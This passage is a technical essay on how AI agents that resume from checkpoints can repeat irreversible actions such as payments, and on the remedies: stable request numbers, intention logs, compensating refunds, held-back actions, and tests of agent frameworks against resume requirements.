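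Software can also make the gap longer than necessary. In one LangGraph workflow in the same study, a single step made the payment and then fetched the receipt, and LangGraph saved its state only after the whole step finished. If fetching the receipt failed, the resumed workflow paid a second time under the same approval. Splitting the step in two would shorten the gap but not remove it.

An operator can choose which mistake to risk by having the agent either send first or save first. Sending first makes sense for a reminder that does no harm if it arrives twice, and saving first makes sense for a large payment that can safely be late.

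### The output commit problem

Elnozahy and colleagues describe the "output commit problem", which is that a system must make sure it can recover its current state before it sends anything to the outside world. Otherwise, an agent could send a payment to a bank, crash, and resume from a point before it had decided to pay.

With random sampling, the resumed agent might instead pay in two instalments, or write a different reference on the transfer. The survey describes a remedy called pessimistic logging, in which the system stores the outcome of each unpredictable event before its effects are visible outside the system. The laptop agent's harness would save the exact tokens of the payment command before sending it. This adds a delay that is negligible compared with the time the model takes to write the command.

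The resumed agent can then repeat the exact request, but it still has no record of whether the bank acted on the original. Elnozahy and colleagues model the outside world as a process that can't keep state or take part in recovery. This model fits a printer well, but a bank keeps a ledger and can answer questions about it. The most effective remedies depend on this.

### A request number that the bank recognizes

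*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with a simulated bank in which duplicate payments occurred in all 10 runs that resumed from a checkpoint before the payment, and in none of 10 runs without a restore. The bank checked for duplicates by comparing request numbers, but the resumed agent had made up a new one.

The remedy is to keep the number the same:

1. Before the payment, the harness creates a number, say 4417, and saves it with the amount and the recipient.
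2. The harness sends the payment request with this number.
3. The bank looks for 4417 among the requests it has already handled. If the number is new, the bank makes the payment and stores the number with the result.
4. After a crash, the harness sends the saved request again, still with number 4417.
5. If the bank already has the number, it returns the stored receipt and moves no money. If it doesn't, it makes the payment now.

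This turns the payment into an idempotent action, one that has the same effect whether the harness sends it once or several times. If $B_k$ stands for what a request with number $k$ does to the bank's accounts $W$, then

$$B_k(B_k(W)) = B_k(W).$$

The agent no longer has to know whether the earlier request arrived, because sending it again is safe in both cases.

The bank must store the number and make the payment as one indivisible step, or a crash at the bank would create the same gap there. It must also keep the number long enough to recognize a late retry. If it deletes numbers after a day, and the agent crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday, the bank will treat the repeated request as a new payment.

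A bank could look for duplicates without using identifying numbers by comparing amounts and recipients. But if the company orders another forty laptops at the same price, the bank would block a payment the company wants to make.

### Keeping a log, and asking the bank

Some services don't accept request numbers. The harness can still keep a log of what it intends to do and what happened. Before the payment it writes "about to pay €36,000, request 4417", and when the receipt arrives it adds "paid". After a crash there are three possibilities:

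- The log has no entry for the payment, so the harness never sent it.
- The log has both entries, so the bank made the payment.
- The log has only the intention, so the outcome is unknown.

The log has to be kept outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, when the operator restores Friday's checkpoint, the log also goes back to Friday and loses its record of every payment made since then.

A log fully solves one version of the problem without the bank's help. Suppose the receipt did arrive, but the operator later returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, but the log has the receipt. Zheng and colleagues propose that when a restored agent is about to take an irreversible action, another language model would compare the new command with the logged ones. If the amount and recipient match, the software would return the old receipt without paying again.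 If they differ, it would block the command until someone confirmed that the agent was meant to act differently this time. The researchers haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

If the receipt never arrived, the log can only show which payment is in doubt. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resends an action after a crash only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise, the system records where the action was going, what it contained and what the system last observed, so that a person can check the action or try to make up for it.

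The agent can also check with the bank by looking up request number 4417, if the bank allows such searches, and continue from the result. If the bank offers only an account statement, the agent can look for a payment of €36,000 to the supplier at about 10:01, though it could mistake another payment of the same amount for this one.

If the bank answers "yes", the payment has gone through, but a "no" may only mean that it hasn't gone through yet. The request could still be in a queue when the agent asks at 10:05 and reach the ledger at 10:06. If the agent pays again after hearing "no", the supplier gets €72,000. Asking is therefore safest when the bank also recognizes request numbers or can cancel a pending request.

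### Undoing a payment

When an agent can't prevent a duplicate, it may be able to reverse it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed this approach for long database jobs that would otherwise block other users for hours. They split a job into a sequence of smaller transactions. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or it runs compensating transactions, which make up for the ones that did. With $T_i$ for the steps and $C_i$ for the actions that compensate for them, a job that fails after step $j$ becomes

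$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

For the laptop agent, $T_1$ might be the order, $T_2$ the payment and $T_3$ a courier booking. If the booking fails, the agent asks for a refund and then cancels the order.

A refund may not fully undo a payment, since the company may be without its money for a week and the bank may charge a fee. A refund is also possible only if the supplier or the bank offers one and the agent knows that it paid. If the harness crashes while requesting the refund, the agent has the same problem again, so the refund needs its own request number.

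### Holding actions back

An email can't be refunded at all. Some newer systems therefore delay such actions until the rest of the work is safely finished. In the system that Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe, this works roughly as follows:

1. The agent calls its tools as usual. A small adapter for each tool classifies the action as reversible, as something the software can postpone, or as irreversible.
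2. Reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, go ahead immediately. Atomix holds the others back and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
3. When every call in the group has finished, Atomix closes the group. It checks that no earlier work on the same resources is unfinished and that nothing the agent relied on has changed.
4. If the checks succeed, Atomix releases the waiting actions. If they fail, it discards them and compensates for the reversible ones in reverse order.

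Atomix treats bank transfers and emails as irreversible, so the payment and a message telling the supplier about it would both wait until step 4. Cordon similarly makes file changes in a temporary copy, puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, and checks the whole task before making any of it final.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen another plan. Atomix sent none of them, while a system that relied only on compensation sent 400 and one that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the unwanted emails went out, so the protection depends on the adapter's writer classifying the tool correctly.

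Another of their tests resembles the lost-receipt case. An agent handled 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, and 10% of its tool calls failed after the action took effect but before the reply came back. The agent finished 63% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 30% with no protection. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again gave 57%, only two tasks fewer than Atomix.

Holding an action back prevents the agent from sending it too early, but the harness still has to send it eventually. If the harness crashes just after releasing the payment, the receipt is missing as before, and the agent again needs a request number. Atomix uses such numbers, but its developers have tested whether they prevent duplicates after a crash only within a single program, and they don't claim the protection holds across several machines.

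Releasing several irreversible actions together is harder still. If Atomix sends the payment and the courier company then rejects the booking, the task is half done. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, no software on the agent's side can rule this out. The bank and the courier would both have to let the agent reserve first and confirm later. The bank would set aside €36,000 and the courier would hold a van. Once both had agreed, the agent would confirm both, and it could safely repeat a confirmation if a reply went missing. Ordinary web services and email servers don't work this way.

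| Remedy | What the other party has to do | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stable request number | Store the number and never act on it twice | Requests repeated after the number has expired |
| Log of intentions and results | Nothing | Whether an action with no logged result took place |
| Asking afterwards | Keep a record that the agent can search | Requests that are still on their way |
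| Compensating action | Offer a refund or cancellation | Effects that nobody can reverse |
| Holding actions back | Nothing for a single action; reserve and confirm for several | A crash while the software is releasing them |

None of these helps with an email that the supplier has already read. The agent can send a correction, but the supplier will still know what the first message said. The same is true of a password the agent has revealed, or a deleted file that nobody has a copy of.

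### What a correct resume requires

Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an agent's tool calls would take effect exactly once. To make such guarantees testable, Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, set out six requirements for software that pauses and resumes agents:

- A resumed run continues from the state the software last saved, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log.
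- Each action takes effect at most once, however often the run stops and resumes.
- If someone deliberately returns to an earlier pause and gives a different answer, the new run follows the new answer.
- The software refuses to save invalid data.
- Each pause accepts only one answer, and a repeated answer has no effect.
- Two recoveries from identical saved records make the same decision about which steps to skip and which to repeat.

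A program that never resumed anything would meet all six, so Khan also requires that runs eventually finish. The software must also be able to distinguish a repeated answer from a request to start a new branch. If a manager's "yes" to the payment arrives twice, the second could be a copy of the same message or a deliberate decision to try again. Khan proves that no program can handle both cases correctly without some distinguishing mark, such as a request number, even if it chooses at random. The reasoning is the same as for the agent that can't determine whether it has paid.

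Khan tested five frameworks with simple scripted steps in place of a language model, so random sampling played no part. A separate ledger counted the actions.

| Framework | Finished work when the run resumed | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not repeated after a planned pause, but repeated after a crash | Ignored a changed answer; saved invalid data without warning |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Not repeated with one method of pausing; repeated with another, as its documentation warns | Followed changed answers; rejected data it couldn't save |
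| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated, although its documentation promises otherwise | Not tested on the other requirements |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not repeated | Could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated | Rejected damaged state with an error |

CrewAI's result shows why the separate ledger was necessary. After the restore, CrewAI rebuilt its state from the starting values and ran a finished step again. Its own counter ended at the correct total, 11, even though the ledger showed that the step had taken effect twice. If that step had been the laptop payment, the company would have paid an extra €36,000 while the agent's records looked correct.

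LangGraph accepted only one answer to a pause when the answers came one after another. But when two processes resumed the same paused run at the same time, the action took effect twice in all 10 repetitions. Khan wrote an add-on that makes each process claim the pause in a shared database before it continues. With the add-on, the action took effect only once each time.

Khan also tested DBOS, which records the result of each step so that a restarted program can reuse it. DBOS met every requirement Khan tested, but it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to respond to a human's answer. Khan stopped DBOS after it had saved the step's result, so the test did not cover a stop while a receipt was still missing.

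These requirements cover the framework's side of the problem. Khan counts an action as done even if its confirmation is lost, and leaves lost confirmations to be handled by request numbers. In another test, Khan killed a process just after an action took effect but before the framework saved it. Every time, the action happened again when the run resumed.

### What the agent can do when the bank won't help

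If the bank recognizes request numbers, the operator doesn't need a copy of the bank's ledger. The number 4417 appears in both the agent's log and the ledger, and it connects the two records well enough for the agent to continue correctly. This limits the view that no snapshot is complete, because a checkpoint can include what the agent needs to find out what it did in the outside world, even though it can't include that world itself.

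If the bank offers neither request numbers nor a way to look up payments, some uncertainty remains, but the log limits it to a single action. The resumed agent can start with a note such as "request 4417, €36,000, sent at 10:01 or not at all, outcome unknown", which is much better than a record that implies the payment never happened.

Software has to write such notes reliably. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of the compensating actions fail in 600 test transactions, and Atomix correctly identified which transactions had left something behind. When they turned this labelling off, Atomix reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean when they weren't.

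With the note, the agent can weigh the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the payment went through, $D$ the cost of paying twice and $L$ the cost of not paying. Sending it again is the cheaper choice only if

$$pD < (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{L}{L+D}.$$

Suppose recovering a duplicate payment would cost €500 in fees and staff time, and paying late would cost €50. The agent should then pay again only if it estimates less than about a 9% chance that the first payment went through. For a reminder email, a duplicate might cost €1 and a missing one €50, so the agent should send it again unless it estimates at least a 98% chance that the first one arrived. For a €36,000 payment, it should usually wait and ask someone in the accounts department to call the bank.

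An agent that is never interrupted can face the same choice, because the bank's reply can still get lost. If the agent already didn't know whether it had paid, a checkpoint that preserves this uncertainty loses nothing. The interruption does harm only if the agent would otherwise have received the reply and nothing stored it in the meantime.
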